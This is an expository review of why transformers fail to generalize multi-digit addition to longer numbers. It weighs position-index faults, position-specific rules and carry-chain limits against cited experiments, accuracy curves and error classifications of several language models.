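Quirke and Barez examined a trained adder in *Understanding Addition in Transformers* and found a less tidy procedure than the compiled program's. Their one-layer model adds five-digit numbers and outputs the leading digit first. For a digit in the middle of the answer, it uses three attention heads, each attending to a different column. One head gives the last digit of the current column's sum. Another indicates whether the next column to the right produces a carry, adds up to exactly 9, or does neither. The third indicates whether the column beyond that produces a carry. The feed-forward network maps each of the 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations to an answer digit.

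The model is unreliable when a carry has to pass through more columns. In 445 + 555 = 1000, the leading 1 depends on the units digits, three columns to the right. The learned procedure is therefore incomplete even at the trained length.

The model computes the last two digits of the answer with a simplified version of this method, because they have fewer columns to their right. For the first two digits, it uses extra attention at the equals sign, in a way that Quirke and Barez did not work out. They therefore describe different algorithms for the first, middle and last digits. But the model uses the same method for all the middle digits, of which a model for 15-digit sums has twelve.

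Length generalization depends heavily on whether those digits share one table of 60 combinations or each have their own copy. Quirke and Barez claim that the feed-forward network has memorized the table for each digit, but say they have not proved this experimentally. They showed that disabling attention at one step usually spoils only one answer digit. This is good evidence that the model calculates each digit at its own step, but weak evidence that the digits have separate rules, because a transformer applies the same weights at every token. The thousands digit can have its own rules only if the network responds to information about position as well as to the digits.

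A follow-up, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024), lists which parts of an adder perform each calculation. The same two heads in the first layer handle the basic digit sum in all five columns, shifting by one token from each column to the next, so at least that part of the routine seems to be shared.

Learning curves are harder to interpret. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) plots the training error of each answer digit and concludes that the model learns each one independently. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) finds that models learn the leading digit first and the units last, the opposite of the order in which carries travel. Separate rules for each digit would produce both results. But a model with one shared table would also learn its digits at different times if it took longer to find the right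 inputs for some columns than for others.

Neural networks can learn the same operation more than once. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, trained networks to add two pairs of numbers, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. They then removed every weight needed for the first pair. Accuracy on the second pair stayed at 94 percent in a feed-forward network and 100 percent in an LSTM (an older type of network that processes its input step by step), so each network had learned addition twice. The researchers suggest that ordinary networks don't tend to separate the routing of information from the calculation performed on it. A transformer has less need to duplicate its rules, because it reuses its weights at every token.

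### Digit circuits and heuristics in language models

Large language models offer more direct evidence of separate calculations. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, studied models such as Llama 3, which read a three-digit number as a single token and output a three-digit answer in one step. They looked for neurons in the feed-forward layers whose activity depends on the digits in one column, and found largely distinct groups for the units, tens and hundreds. They then replaced one group's activity with its activity from another sum. For example, when the model was adding 347 and 231, they inserted the units group's activity from 261 + 512 = 773. Only the units digit of the answer changed, from 578 to 573.

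In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, this kind of swap produced exactly the expected answer in 51 percent of additions when it targeted the units digit, 33 percent for the tens and 68.5 percent for the hundreds. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 24, 15 and 33.5 percent, so these groups are probably only part of the mechanism. When the inserted activity came from a sum with a carry, the model usually changed the digit without passing on the carry, which suggests that other parts of the network handle carries.

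These results do not show that a model needs a separate rule for every column of a long sum. A model that outputs three digits at once would be expected to use separate groups of neurons, because one group cannot add three different pairs of digits at the same time. Baeumel and colleagues also tested Gemma 2, which outputs one digit at a time. Just before it wrote the hundreds digit, they found a large group of neurons for the hundreds, a smaller one for the tens and none for the units. They interpret these groups as circuits for particular digit positions. The large group could equally be a general routine for the next digit, which the model would use again for the tens and the units. Testing that would require looking at the same neurons one step later, when the model writes the tens digit.

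Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many narrow rules that each make the right answer slightly more likely. For example, one neuron in Llama 3 activates on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68 = 158. The researchers classified 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation as heuristics of this kind. When they disabled all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems covered by that heuristic fell from 95 percent by an average of 29 percentage points.

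A rule for results between 150 and 180 does not extend to 30-digit numbers. But these models read each number as one token, so they did not have to locate its digits and barely needed the position index. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models that read single digits might work differently. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that many of the heuristics are fragments of digit circuits. For example, a neuron that responds to results from 900 to 999 belongs to their hundreds group, and one that responds to even results belongs to their units group. The two accounts are compatible, though Baeumel and colleagues checked only a small selection of neurons.

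### Position-specific rules

These findings make position-specific rules a plausible third explanation. In the notation above, a model trained on 20-digit sums would have separate functions f₁ to f₂₀. Even if they all produced the same results, the model would have no single f to use for column 21.

Such a model would fail even with a perfect index. It could find the right two digits and carry for column 21, but it would have no rule for combining them in that column. Further training would fix only one column at a time, so learning from 21-digit sums would give it rules for column 21 but not for column 22.

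That last prediction alone does not rule out a broken index, because a model with learned absolute embeddings also has to learn each new position separately, even if it has a single routine for adding. But it has less to learn at each position than a model with position-specific rules. Suppose the extra training includes only digits from 0 to 4 in column 21. The model with a single routine could learn to find the column from these examples and then add 7 and 8 there without having seen those digits in that column, while the other model would still have no rule for 7 + 8 there.

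The same idea gives a test that doesn't need longer sums. If 7 + 8 never occurs in the hundreds column during training but is common in every other column, a model with a shared routine should still get it right there, while a model with separate rules for each column should not.

### A missing algorithm or a badly posed question?

By the definitions used so far, a model that relies on position-specific rules is missing the algorithm. This classification is sensible, because someone who had memorized twenty addition tables, one for each column, without noticing that they were all the same would not know how to add. The repair is also the same as for other missing algorithms, since the model has to learn a routine that applies to any column.

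There are two reasons to think the question is badly posed. The first comes from the puzzle about plus and quus. Both explanations depend on what a model would do if it had the right digits, which is a claim about its dispositions. Barman and colleagues point out that appealing to dispositions does not solve the puzzle, because a sceptic can still ask how anyone knows that the disposition is to add and not to "quadd". This is a problem for anyone who judges a model only by its answers, but it is less serious when researchers can examine the weights. In the compiled adder, anyone can read the rules and see that they do not depend on the column. That would not satisfy Kripke's sceptic, who wants to know what justifies an answer, but a diagnosis only has to establish which parts of the network produce it.

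The other reason is harder to dismiss. In a model with position-specific rules, the position signal both helps to find the digits and selects the rule for combining them. Suppose a researcher supplies the right digits for column 21 but replaces its position signal with the one for column 20. The model then applies its rule for column 20 and writes the correct digit. We could say that the researcher repaired the index, since only the position signal changed, but it would be equally fair to say that the researcher gave column 21 a rule that the model did not have for it. The experiment cannot decide between these descriptions, because they differ only in whether selecting a rule counts as part of the index.

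For a model with a completely separate rule for every column, "missing algorithm" is still the better description, because nothing in the model connects the new column to any of its rules. Models that share only some rules between columns are harder to classify. The adder that Quirke and Barez studied has one method for the middle digits and another for the first two. If a similar model were given a six-digit sum, a column that used to be near the front would now be in the middle. The model would already have a suitable method for that column, but its position signal might select the one for leading digits, and it would then get the digit wrong even with the right inputs.

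## Is the difficulty more digits or longer carry chains?

When a sum grows from 20 digits to 30, a model has to find digits in new positions. The carrying can also get harder, because more columns may produce a carry and a single carry can travel further. Any of these changes could explain why a model gets the longer sum wrong, so a useful test has to vary the number of digits and the length of the carry chains separately.

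A carry chain starts in a column whose two digits add up to 10 or more. It continues through every column whose digits add up to exactly 9, because the incoming carry turns the 9 into 10. In 381 + 619, the units add up to 10 and the tens and hundreds each add up to 9, so the carry from the units passes through both other columns and the answer is 1000. Any other total ends the chain, because a column that adds up to 10 or more produces a carry whether or not it receives one, and a column that adds up to 8 or less never produces one.

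### Long chains are rare in random sums

Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 add up to 10 or more and 10 add up to 9. In a sum of random digits, each column therefore creates a carry of its own with probability 0.45 and passes on an incoming one with probability 0.10. The probability that a carry starts in a given column and crosses at least k more is

0.45 × 0.1^k

For two columns this is 0.0045. The expected number of carries that cross at least two columns is about 0.09 in a 20-digit sum and 0.45 in a 100-digit sum. The exact figures are 0.08 and 0.44, because a carry that starts in one of the last two columns has no room to cross two more. Making the numbers ten times longer adds only about one column to the longest chain in a typical random sum.

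*Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks*, by Sabbaghi and colleagues, reports a figure that fits this formula. In random 50-digit sums, carry chains of up to four columns, counting the one where the carry starts, account for 99.8 percent of cases.

A test on longer random sums therefore hardly tests longer chains, but it does involve more carries, because about half of all columns produce one. A 20-digit sum has about 10 carries and a 100-digit sum about 50. Some carry errors in large models seem to occur independently of each other. If each carry had an independent 1 percent chance of going wrong, accuracy would fall from 90 to 61 percent without any chain getting longer.

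Random training data has the same gap. A carry that crosses at least ten columns occurs about once in 740 million random 40-digit sums, so a training set of such sums will almost certainly not contain one. Some researchers therefore test models on sums with the longest possible carry chain, but a 50-digit sum of this kind has both more digits than the training sums and a carry that must cross 49 columns.

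### Index hints and the order of the answer

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues used both kinds of test. They trained six-layer transformers on numbers up to a maximum length, which they varied, and tested them on 50-digit numbers. They ran each version 20 times with different random starting weights. The models used learned absolute position embeddings, but the researchers put several sums in each training input and shifted the inputs at random, so every position vector was trained. Models trained on plain addition still failed on longer sums, which untrained position vectors cannot explain.

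The researchers then added index hints, as in "a5b4 + a3b7", and the model also writes these hints in its answer. After it writes "b", it can search for the earlier b's and read the digit that follows each one. Transformers learn this kind of search easily, and it does not require working out how far back the digits are.

With these hints, the results depended on the order of the answer and on the carries in the training sums:

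| Order of the answer | Training sums | Random 50-digit sums | 50-digit sums with the longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Random | Strong generalization | No generalization |
| Reversed | Random | Strong generalization | Most runs perfect once the training numbers went beyond 40 digits |
| Ordinary | Balanced carries | Strong generalization | Strong generalization |

The order matters because a reversed answer records the carries. When a model adds 381 and 619 backwards, it writes 0 for the units and carries 1. The tens digits, 8 and 1, add up to 9, so the 0 it writes there shows that a carry came in from the units and another went on to the hundreds. However long the chain is, the model needs only the column it has just finished to work out the next carry.

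In ordinary order, the model has to write the leading 1 of 1000 first. To do that, it has to search to the right for the first column that does not add up to 9 and check whether that column creates a carry. Zhou and colleagues wrote both methods as programs for a transformer. The program for ordinary order was much longer, so they expected that method to be harder to learn.

Balanced carry sampling first draws the length of the carry chain uniformly from zero up to the length of the number. It then places the chain at random in the first number and chooses the second number to produce it. This made long chains common in training, and models that wrote the answer in ordinary order could handle them at 50 digits.

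### A missing procedure or a failed search?

These results suggest that the difficulty lies in the carrying procedure. The hints were enough for random 50-digit sums in ordinary order, and changing the training sums fixed the failure on long carry chains with the same hints and position encoding.

Training on random sums also does little to make a model learn the full procedure. Suppose a model checks only the next four columns to the right and treats the incoming carry as zero if the digits in each one add up to 9. It would still get more than 99 percent of random 50-digit sums right. It would always fail on the longest chains, and its procedure would be incomplete even at the trained lengths.

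However, finding the start of a carry is also a lookup. The hints show which digits belong together but not which column decides a carry. A model could have a general method of searching for that column and still fail when the search has to cover an unfamiliar distance. Its position index would then be at fault, by the definition used so far. Balanced carry sampling does not rule this out, because long chains give the model practice in long searches as well as in the carrying rule. The success of reversing the answer does not rule it out either, because reversal removes the long search.

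Even with the hints, the models still depended on their position encoding. Zhou and colleagues found that models with rotary encoding generalized less well on the same tasks. After finding the right label, a model still needs position information to read the token next to it.

Another weakness of testing on sums with the longest carry chain is that the answer is always a 1, a row of zeros and a final digit. In these sums, every column above the units adds up to 9 and receives a carry. Under balanced carry sampling, most long runs of columns that add up to 9 in training receive a carry, so a model could learn to assume the carry without checking for it. Testing the same model on both 381 + 618 = 999 and 381 + 619 = 1000 would expose this shortcut.

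### Longer chains at a fixed length

Sabbaghi and colleagues tested the effects of number length and carry-chain length separately. They trained a transformer with a relative position encoding on sums of up to five digits, padding the numbers so that matching digits were always the same distance apart. In a version of the task without carries, the model had no difficulty with longer numbers. On 40-digit sums with carries, accuracy fell sharply as the carry chains got longer.

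Many carries in a row had little effect on accuracy when each column created its own carry, so the number of carries was not the main problem. Including more long carry chains in the five-digit training sums helped the model do better on 40-digit sums, even those with chains longer than five columns.

Their explanation is that the model learns to use a fixed set of nearby columns, as many as the training sums require. This would be a missing algorithm, because a function of five columns cannot use the digits in a sixth. But the model got some longer chains right, so the limit cannot have been strict.

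Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, tested models on sums of about 20 digits. They first trained the models, which had no position encoding, on numbers of up to 10 digits. The models then answered slightly longer sums and trained on their own answers, with the numbers growing by one digit per round until they reached 19 digits. The test contained at least 500 sums for each carry-chain length. The researchers had to construct these sums because random sampling would need about seven million 20-digit sums to find 500 carries that cross at least five columns.

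The models that used reversed numbers were nearly perfect at every chain length. Those that used ordinary order were still right 80 percent of the time when a carry crossed the whole sum, although long chains were very rare in their training. So training on random sums does not always leave a model with a method that covers only a few columns. These models did much better than those of Zhou and colleagues, which failed completely, but their test sums were only one digit longer than the longest training sums, and they had neither hints nor a position encoding. We cannot tell from this comparison which of these differences mattered.

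Writing the same numbers in another base also changes the carry chains. Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, trained transformers on one step of the Collatz map, which halves an even number and turns an odd number n into 3n + 1. Multiplying by 3 creates carries, but in base 6 they never form chains. Three times a digit leaves a remainder of 0 or 3 when divided by 6, so an incoming carry of at most 2 cannot raise the remainder to 6 and cause a further carry. In base 8, the digits 2 and 5 can pass a carry on.

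Models needed about 410 different training numbers to reach 90 percent accuracy in base 6 and about 6,200 in base 8, even though numbers are longer in base 6. The largest number in the experiment, 200,000, has seven digits in base 6 and six in base 8. If length caused the difficulty, base 6 should have required more training. The same number has five digits in both base 12 and base 16, but models needed about 1,700 training numbers in base 12, where carries cannot form chains, and about 5,500 in base 16, where they can.

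Gomezjurado Gonzalez planned these comparisons before training, which makes them more convincing. The test numbers came from the same range as the training numbers, so the comparisons show that chains can make a task harder to learn even at positions the model saw in training. They do not show what happens at untrained lengths.

### Crossing length with chain depth

To separate the two causes, researchers could train a model on random sums of up to 20 digits and test it on four kinds of sum. The test sums have either 20 or 30 digits, and contain either one carry that crosses 14 columns or no carry that crosses any. Every test sum has exactly 15 carries, so the number of carries cannot explain a difference in accuracy. With shorter numbers, for example, 2381 + 1619 = 4000 and 2387 + 1735 = 4122 both have three carries. In the first, a single carry from the units crosses the tens and hundreds,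 while in the second the units, tens and hundreds each create their own.

The possible faults predict different results:

| Fault | 20 digits, no chain | 20 digits, long chain | 30 digits, no chain | 30 digits, long chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken position index, but a general carrying procedure | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Procedure that covers only short chains, but a working index | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
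| General search for the start of a carry that breaks down in longer sums | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Separate rules for each trained column | Right | Right or wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Broken index and a procedure that covers only short chains | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

This test can show whether the length of carry chains matters, but it cannot always distinguish a model that learned separate rules for each column from one with a broken position index, because both fail on 30-digit sums that have no carry chains.

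Zhou and colleagues' models with hints and ordinary digit order were right on long random sums but wrong on long sums with long carry chains. This result fits two rows, one for a procedure that covers only short chains and one for a search that breaks down in longer sums. Testing long chains in sums of trained length would decide between them, but Zhou and colleagues published long-chain results only for 50-digit sums. Sabbaghi and colleagues' results are for 40-digit sums, so they don't decide between the two either.

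No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested all four kinds of sum with the number of carries held fixed. In experiments with mazes, Lee and colleagues lengthened the path to be found while keeping the maze at 30 points, then separately added points while keeping the path at nine steps. They did not vary path length and maze size together, and the models trained on their own answers as the mazes got harder.

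*A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition* (2025) reports the closest experiment on addition. Very small models learned three-digit addition in bases 3 to 5 with different carry functions, which are rules for what to carry, and then had to add numbers of up to ten digits. Models with the simplest carry functions generalized well, and their lead over the others grew as the numbers got longer. Since all the models had to find the same digits, the growing gap is evidence that carrying contributes to failures on longer sums. But the experiment varied the carry function, so it cannot show how much of the difficulty in ordinary addition comes from long chains.

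Another option is to split addition into separate tasks. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) studies whether models can transfer length generalization from one task to another. In one of its tasks, the model ignores carries and writes only the last digit of each column's total. In another, it only marks where carries occur. If a model failed at the digit-only task on 30-digit numbers, long carry chains could not be the reason.

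## What does the shape of the accuracy curve show?

Most studies of length generalization begin with a plot of exact-match accuracy against the number of digits, and the shape of the curve can suggest what went wrong. A sudden drop at the first untrained length suggests a broken position index, because the model has reached positions for which it has no signal. If accuracy declines slowly, the procedure may be imperfect, since small mistakes add up over more columns. Sabbaghi and colleagues reason this way about a sudden drop. Their model with absolute position encoding did far worse on six-digit sums than on five-digit ones, and they attribute this to the encoding, which does not reflect that addition works the same way in every column.

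The accuracy curve alone cannot show whether they are right about their model, partly because exact-match scoring changes the curve's shape.

### How digit errors compound

Suppose a model gets each answer digit right with probability p, and its errors are independent. It then gets all n digits right with probability

exact match = pⁿ

If a model has a 99 percent chance of getting each digit right, independently of the others, it will get 82 percent of 20-digit sums completely right but only 37 percent of 100-digit sums, even though its accuracy per digit is the same. To get 98 percent of 100-digit sums right, it would need 99.98 percent accuracy on each digit.

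When p also falls with length, a smooth decline can look like a cliff. Suppose a model trained on up to 20 digits loses half a percentage point of digit accuracy with every extra digit:

| Digits in each number | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits right | 100% | 97.5% | 95% | 92.5% | 90% |
| Sums right | 100% | 53% | 21% | 7% | 1% |

This model still gets nine out of ten digits right at 40 digits, but a researcher who tested it only at 20, 30 and 40 digits would see it collapse just past the trained length.

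The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same argument about model size. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the arithmetic accuracy of GPT-3 models seemed to jump as the models grew, especially when the answers were long. The improvement looked smooth when they instead used token edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to correct an answer. The survey questions whether this distance is a good measure of arithmetic. This doubt is reasonable, because if a model leaves out one digit in the middle of an answer, the distance is only one, but every digit to the left of the gap is in the wrong column.

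Real errors need not be independent. If 1 percent of the digits in a set of 20-digit answers are wrong, exact match could be as high as 99 percent, if every digit is wrong in the answers that contain errors, or as low as 80 percent, if no answer contains more than one error. The formula is therefore most useful for checking whether compounding can explain a decline.

### Sudden drops

A missing algorithm can also cause a cliff. Suppose a model is trained on random sums of up to 20 digits. Its position index is perfect, but its carrying routine can pass a carry through at most three further columns. On sums with the longest possible carry chain, it scores 100 percent up to four digits and zero from five digits on, so the cliff is well within the trained range. On random sums, which rarely contain long chains, it scores about 99.9 percent at 20 digits and 99.6 percent at 100.

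Duan, Shi and Xu (2023), in *From Interpolation to Extrapolation*, found the same sharp drop in accuracy with two different position encodings. They trained small transformers to add numbers up to about a million, most of which had six digits, and to write the answer backwards. The models got every six-digit sum right and every ten-digit sum wrong with both the original sine and cosine encoding and rotary encoding.

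Accuracy drops sharply with both encodings, which signal position in different ways, so the drop is not evidence of a defect specific to either. The training data may matter more. Duan and colleagues padded the numbers with zeros to a fixed length, so matching digits stayed in the same positions and the same distance apart. A model could solve these sums with one fixed set of lookups or with separate rules for each column, and both methods would fail on a longer layout.

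Another model used ALiBi, an encoding that lowers attention scores in proportion to distance, and scored close to zero on anything longer than three or four digits. Its score of zero on ten-digit sums looks like the other two models' scores, but this model had not learned to add six-digit numbers either.

*To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) reports a similar failure in Mamba, a non-transformer model that reads its input one token at a time into a running memory and needs no position encoding. After training on five-digit sums, Mamba was perfect at that length but had little or no success with longer ones, so this kind of failure does not require a faulty position encoding. But Mamba also failed on longer numbers when it only had to copy them into a calculator command, so its failure on longer sums is not good evidence of a missing algorithm either.

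### Gradual declines

*NCPU* (2026) describes a case that fits the usual reading of a slow decline. The model, a grid of cells that all follow the same local rule, learns to add binary numbers. When it trained only on two-bit numbers, it never saw a carry pass through a middle column, and its accuracy declined steadily as the numbers got longer. After training on numbers of three or more bits, it did equally well at every longer length.

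A faulty lookup can produce a gradual decline too. Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers on a task without arithmetic. The input is a row of zeros and ones followed by a number k, and the model has to output the digit at position k. Its encoding gives each token its position and the square of its position. The attention score of a token Δ places after the target then differs from the target's score by

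Δ(2χk² + ℓk + φ) + Δ²(χk + δ)

where χ, ℓ, φ and δ are combinations of trained weights. If χ, ℓ and φ are zero and δ is negative, the score always peaks at the target. But training only brings χ close to zero, and because the formula multiplies it by k², an error that is harmless early in the row can move the peak further along. For example, if χ is positive and one ten-thousandth the size of δ, the peak is a quarter of a place off at position 50 and a whole place off at position 100.

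This head would read the right digit up to about position 70 and the wrong one after that. With targets chosen at random, accuracy would decline gradually as the rows got longer, because a larger share of the targets would lie beyond position 70.

Zhu and Chiang trained on rows of up to 51 digits. Over 20 runs, accuracy on rows of 511 digits averaged 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Models with smaller values of χ and ℓ tended to do better on longer rows, and a redesign that stopped the k² term from growing raised the average to 85 percent. Attention dilution could also cause accuracy to decline slowly in a model whose adding procedure is sound.

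Some declines start slowly and then steepen. Duan and colleagues quote results from Jelassi, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2023), *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, for a model with relative position encoding. Its accuracy was 99.9 percent at 10 digits, 97.2 percent at 15 and 21.3 percent at 20. If per-digit accuracy had stayed the same from 15 digits to 20, compounding errors would have lowered exact match only to about 96 percent.

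Jelassi and colleagues found that most wrong answers to 20-digit sums had only a few wrong digits, usually in the two highest places, so mistakes did not build up evenly along the number. They also found that almost all the failures involved at least three carries, with two in a row. But more than 98 percent of random 20-digit sums fit this description, so failures would usually fit it whether or not carrying caused them.

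### Fragile success at 100 digits

Zhou, Alon and colleagues combined several aids to finding digits. They wrote the numbers backwards with index hints and used a relative encoding called FIRE, which adds to each attention score a learned function of

log(cd + 1) / log(c·max(L, i) + 1)

where d is the distance to the token, i is the position of the query, and c and L are trained numbers. The ratio stays between 0 and 1 however long the input is. During training, they also drew the position numbers at random, in increasing order, from a range that exceeded the longest test input. This gave the model practice with large positions and distances.

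The model had 25 million parameters and trained on 30 million random sums of up to 40 digits. The best of ten runs was more than 98 percent accurate at 100 digits, so it must have learned a procedure that also works in columns beyond the 40 it trained on. With rotary encoding, KerpleLog (which lowers attention scores with the logarithm of distance) or no position encoding, the accuracy of even the best runs declined visibly beyond 60 digits.

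The ten FIRE runs differed only in their random starting weights. All reached a training loss close to zero and perfect accuracy at the trained lengths, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely. That accuracy also depended heavily on the order of the training data and fluctuated during training.

The length at which accuracy dropped also depended on the training lengths. Models trained on up to 10 digits failed on longer sums, while those trained on up to 20 digits could handle 25, and those trained on up to 30 could handle 45. With the same encoding and number format, one model failed at 11 digits and another had near-perfect accuracy at 100.

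The FIRE models' errors were spread over all positions and were about as common with a carry as without. Apart from two runs with almost no correct answers, more than 90 percent of wrong answers had a single wrong digit. Independent errors would produce a similar pattern. If a model got 82 percent of 100-digit sums right and its errors were independent, about 90 percent of its wrong answers would have just one wrong digit.

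Zhou and colleagues suggest that brief failures of attention may cause these errors. That is plausible because a missing rule should cause more errors in some columns or with some digits than others. Their conclusion that carries are not a major obstacle to length generalization is harder to accept. They tested 1,000 random sums at each length, and at 100 digits only about four would contain a carry that crosses four or more columns.

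Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, studied variation between runs on a larger scale. They trained 200 models of each size on reversed sums of up to 35 digits with index hints, and tested them at 40 digits. At many sizes, the runs split into a successful group and a failing group. To check whether exact match had created the split, the researchers also used a continuous measure, the loss on the worst digit of each answer, and still found the two groups.

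Averaging accuracy over several runs can hide how each model fails. If ten models each fail suddenly, but at different lengths, their mean accuracy falls in ten small steps and looks like a gradual decline.

The split does not show which fault the failing models have, because they share a position encoding with the successful ones but each model has to learn how to use it. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) links sudden gains in language models to learning the attention patterns a task needs, which happens at different times with different random seeds. Runs of one model can also fail in different ways. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) describes ten runs of a tiny cellular automaton, of which three succeeded, five misaligned their carries and two got gradually worse.

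### Accuracy by digit position

A more useful plot shows the accuracy of each answer digit at each length, with every run drawn separately. *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (2024) reports the accuracy of each digit for models with absolute position encoding trained on four- or five-digit numbers. On sums with up to nine digits, the models almost always got the lowest four or five digits right. Accuracy fell sharply at the next digit and was close to zero for the seventh, eighth and ninth.

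These models could still find and add the low-order digits, though an exact-match score would not have shown this. Their accuracy on the highest digits was below the 10 percent expected from guessing, so they were probably making a consistent mistake, such as ending the answer early.

Duan and colleagues give a similar example from a model that adds 1 to a number. The input has 20 digits and ends in 19, so only the last two digits change and the model can copy the other 18. It got the lowest six digits right, then failed at the point where its attention stopped following the correct digits. No carry goes beyond the tens digit, so a faulty carrying routine cannot be the cause. But the model could have learned a separate copying rule for each trained column.

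Counting positions from both ends of the answer helps identify the fault. Suppose a model trained on up to 20 digits first goes wrong at the 21st digit from the right of a 30-digit answer, which is the tenth from the left. If the model fails because it wasn't trained on columns past the 20th, the errors in 40-digit answers should also start at the 21st digit from the right. If the fault depends on the distance from the leading digit, they should start at the tenth from the left. Counting from both ends also reveals a missing digit, because the digits on each side of the gap match the correct answer when counted from their own end.

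One wrong digit can lead to others, because the model uses its earlier output to calculate the next digit. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) avoids this by supplying the correct earlier digits at every step. Accuracy still fell when the numbers had more than the eight digits used in training, so earlier mistakes were not the only cause of the failures.

A plot from one point in training can also mislead. Kruthoff trained a model on three-digit sums and tested it on six-digit ones. Accuracy fell from about 20 percent at epoch 500 to 2 percent at epoch 1,000 as the model got worse at the first position. Its attention patterns at untrained positions also deteriorated. In *Extrapolation by Association*, accuracy on longer sums fluctuated during training and differed between runs on the same data.

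The test sums should include highly regular numbers as well as random ones. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) cites earlier work on the Neural GPU, a network designed to learn algorithms. In that work, a few training runs produced models that could handle 2,000-digit numbers, but every trained model failed on some highly regular inputs.

With these plots, some patterns favour one explanation over the other:

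| Pattern | Explanation it favours | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Low-order digits right up to the trained number of columns, higher digits wrong | Neither, since untrained positions and position-specific rules both fit | None |
| Errors only where a carry has crossed many columns, even at trained lengths | Missing algorithm | Strong |
| Rare single-digit errors, spread evenly over trained and untrained columns | General procedure with an unreliable index | Moderate |
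| Skipped digits, with correct digits on both sides of the gap | Broken position index | Moderate |
| Errors mainly in the leading digits at every length | Either, since both lookup and carrying can fail there | Weak |
| Large differences between runs with the same encoding and data | Neither, though the encoding alone cannot be the cause | None |

The carry pattern is strong evidence only if it appears at trained lengths, because on longer sums a failed search for the start of the carry would cause the same errors.

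## What do shifted digits and wrong carries show?

The digits of a wrong answer can point to its cause, as 18396 and 5173 did for 4826 + 1357. Bie and colleagues sorted the errors of six of the models they tested this way, using sums of up to 100 digits. They gave each model 100 random sums at every length and asked for only the answer. They checked whether each wrong answer fitted a sum with one number out of place or a wrong carry in a borderline column.

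### How the researchers sorted wrong answers

A misalignment error is an answer that fits the sum of the two numbers with one of them shifted by one or more columns. For each wrong answer, the researchers shifted one number by up to ten places in either direction and added again. If the first six digits of the model's answer matched any of these 20 sums, they counted it as misaligned, unless the model had simply repeated one of the two numbers. The correct answer to 555555 + 123456 is 679011, and these are some of the shifted versions:

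| Shift | Sum after the shift | Misaligned answers begin with |
|---|---|---|
| First number, one place left | 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006 | 567900 |
| Second number, one place left | 555555 + 1234560 = 1790115 | 179011 |
| First number, two places left | 55555500 + 123456 = 55678956 | 556789 |

A random answer would match one of the 20 possible openings only 0.002 percent of the time, because there are about a million six-digit openings. The researchers required only six digits to match because models tend to make further errors later in an answer.

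A close carry error is a carry made when the column total, including any incoming carry, is 9, or omitted when it is 10. In 11 + 19 = 30, an answer that begins with 2 omits the carry from the units, which add up to 10. In 10 + 19 = 29, an answer that begins with 3 includes a carry even though the units add up to only 9. The researchers compared each answer with the correct one from left to right and classified only the first wrong digit. About 19 percent of columns in random sums have a total of 9 or 10, so a random wrong digit would count as a close carry error only about 2 percent of the time.

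The researchers counted answers that were at least 50 percent too long as runaway errors, even if they also fitted another class. A few of these ran to thousands of digits. The researchers checked the rest for misalignment first and then for close carries. This order made little difference because only 543 answers fitted both classes, while 8,081 fitted only misalignment and 9,347 fitted only a close carry.

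### What the models got wrong

The two classes covered most of every model's errors:

| Model | Errors that fit either class | Most common shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | One digit |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | Three digits |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | Three digits |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | Less consistent in direction |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | One digit |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | One digit |

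Accuracy fell with length in Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but for different reasons. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, while most of the other two models' errors were misalignments.

The two classes leave 37 percent of GPT-5's errors and 44 percent of Gemma's unexplained. Some of these could still be failures of the position index, which the misalignment test probably undercounts because it catches only shifts that start at the first digit. If a model wrote 30 correct digits and then skipped a column, every later digit would be out of place, but the opening digits would not match any shifted sum.

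These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested newer but much smaller models on multiplication and found an error pattern that fits neither class. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, it was off by an even number 92.7 percent of the time, compared with about 44 percent expected by chance. Gemma and Llama models of similar size showed no such pattern. Some of the unexplained addition errors could also have a cause unrelated to shifts or carries.

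### Shifts of one token

The most common misalignment in Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o was a shift of three digits, and both models appear to use three-digit tokens. In the Gemini and Gemma models, which use one-digit tokens, it was a shift of one digit. The most common misalignment in all five models was therefore a shift of exactly one token. A faulty position index would produce this pattern because a model looks up tokens, however many digits they contain. There is no reason to expect errors from a faulty rule for adding or carrying to follow token boundaries.

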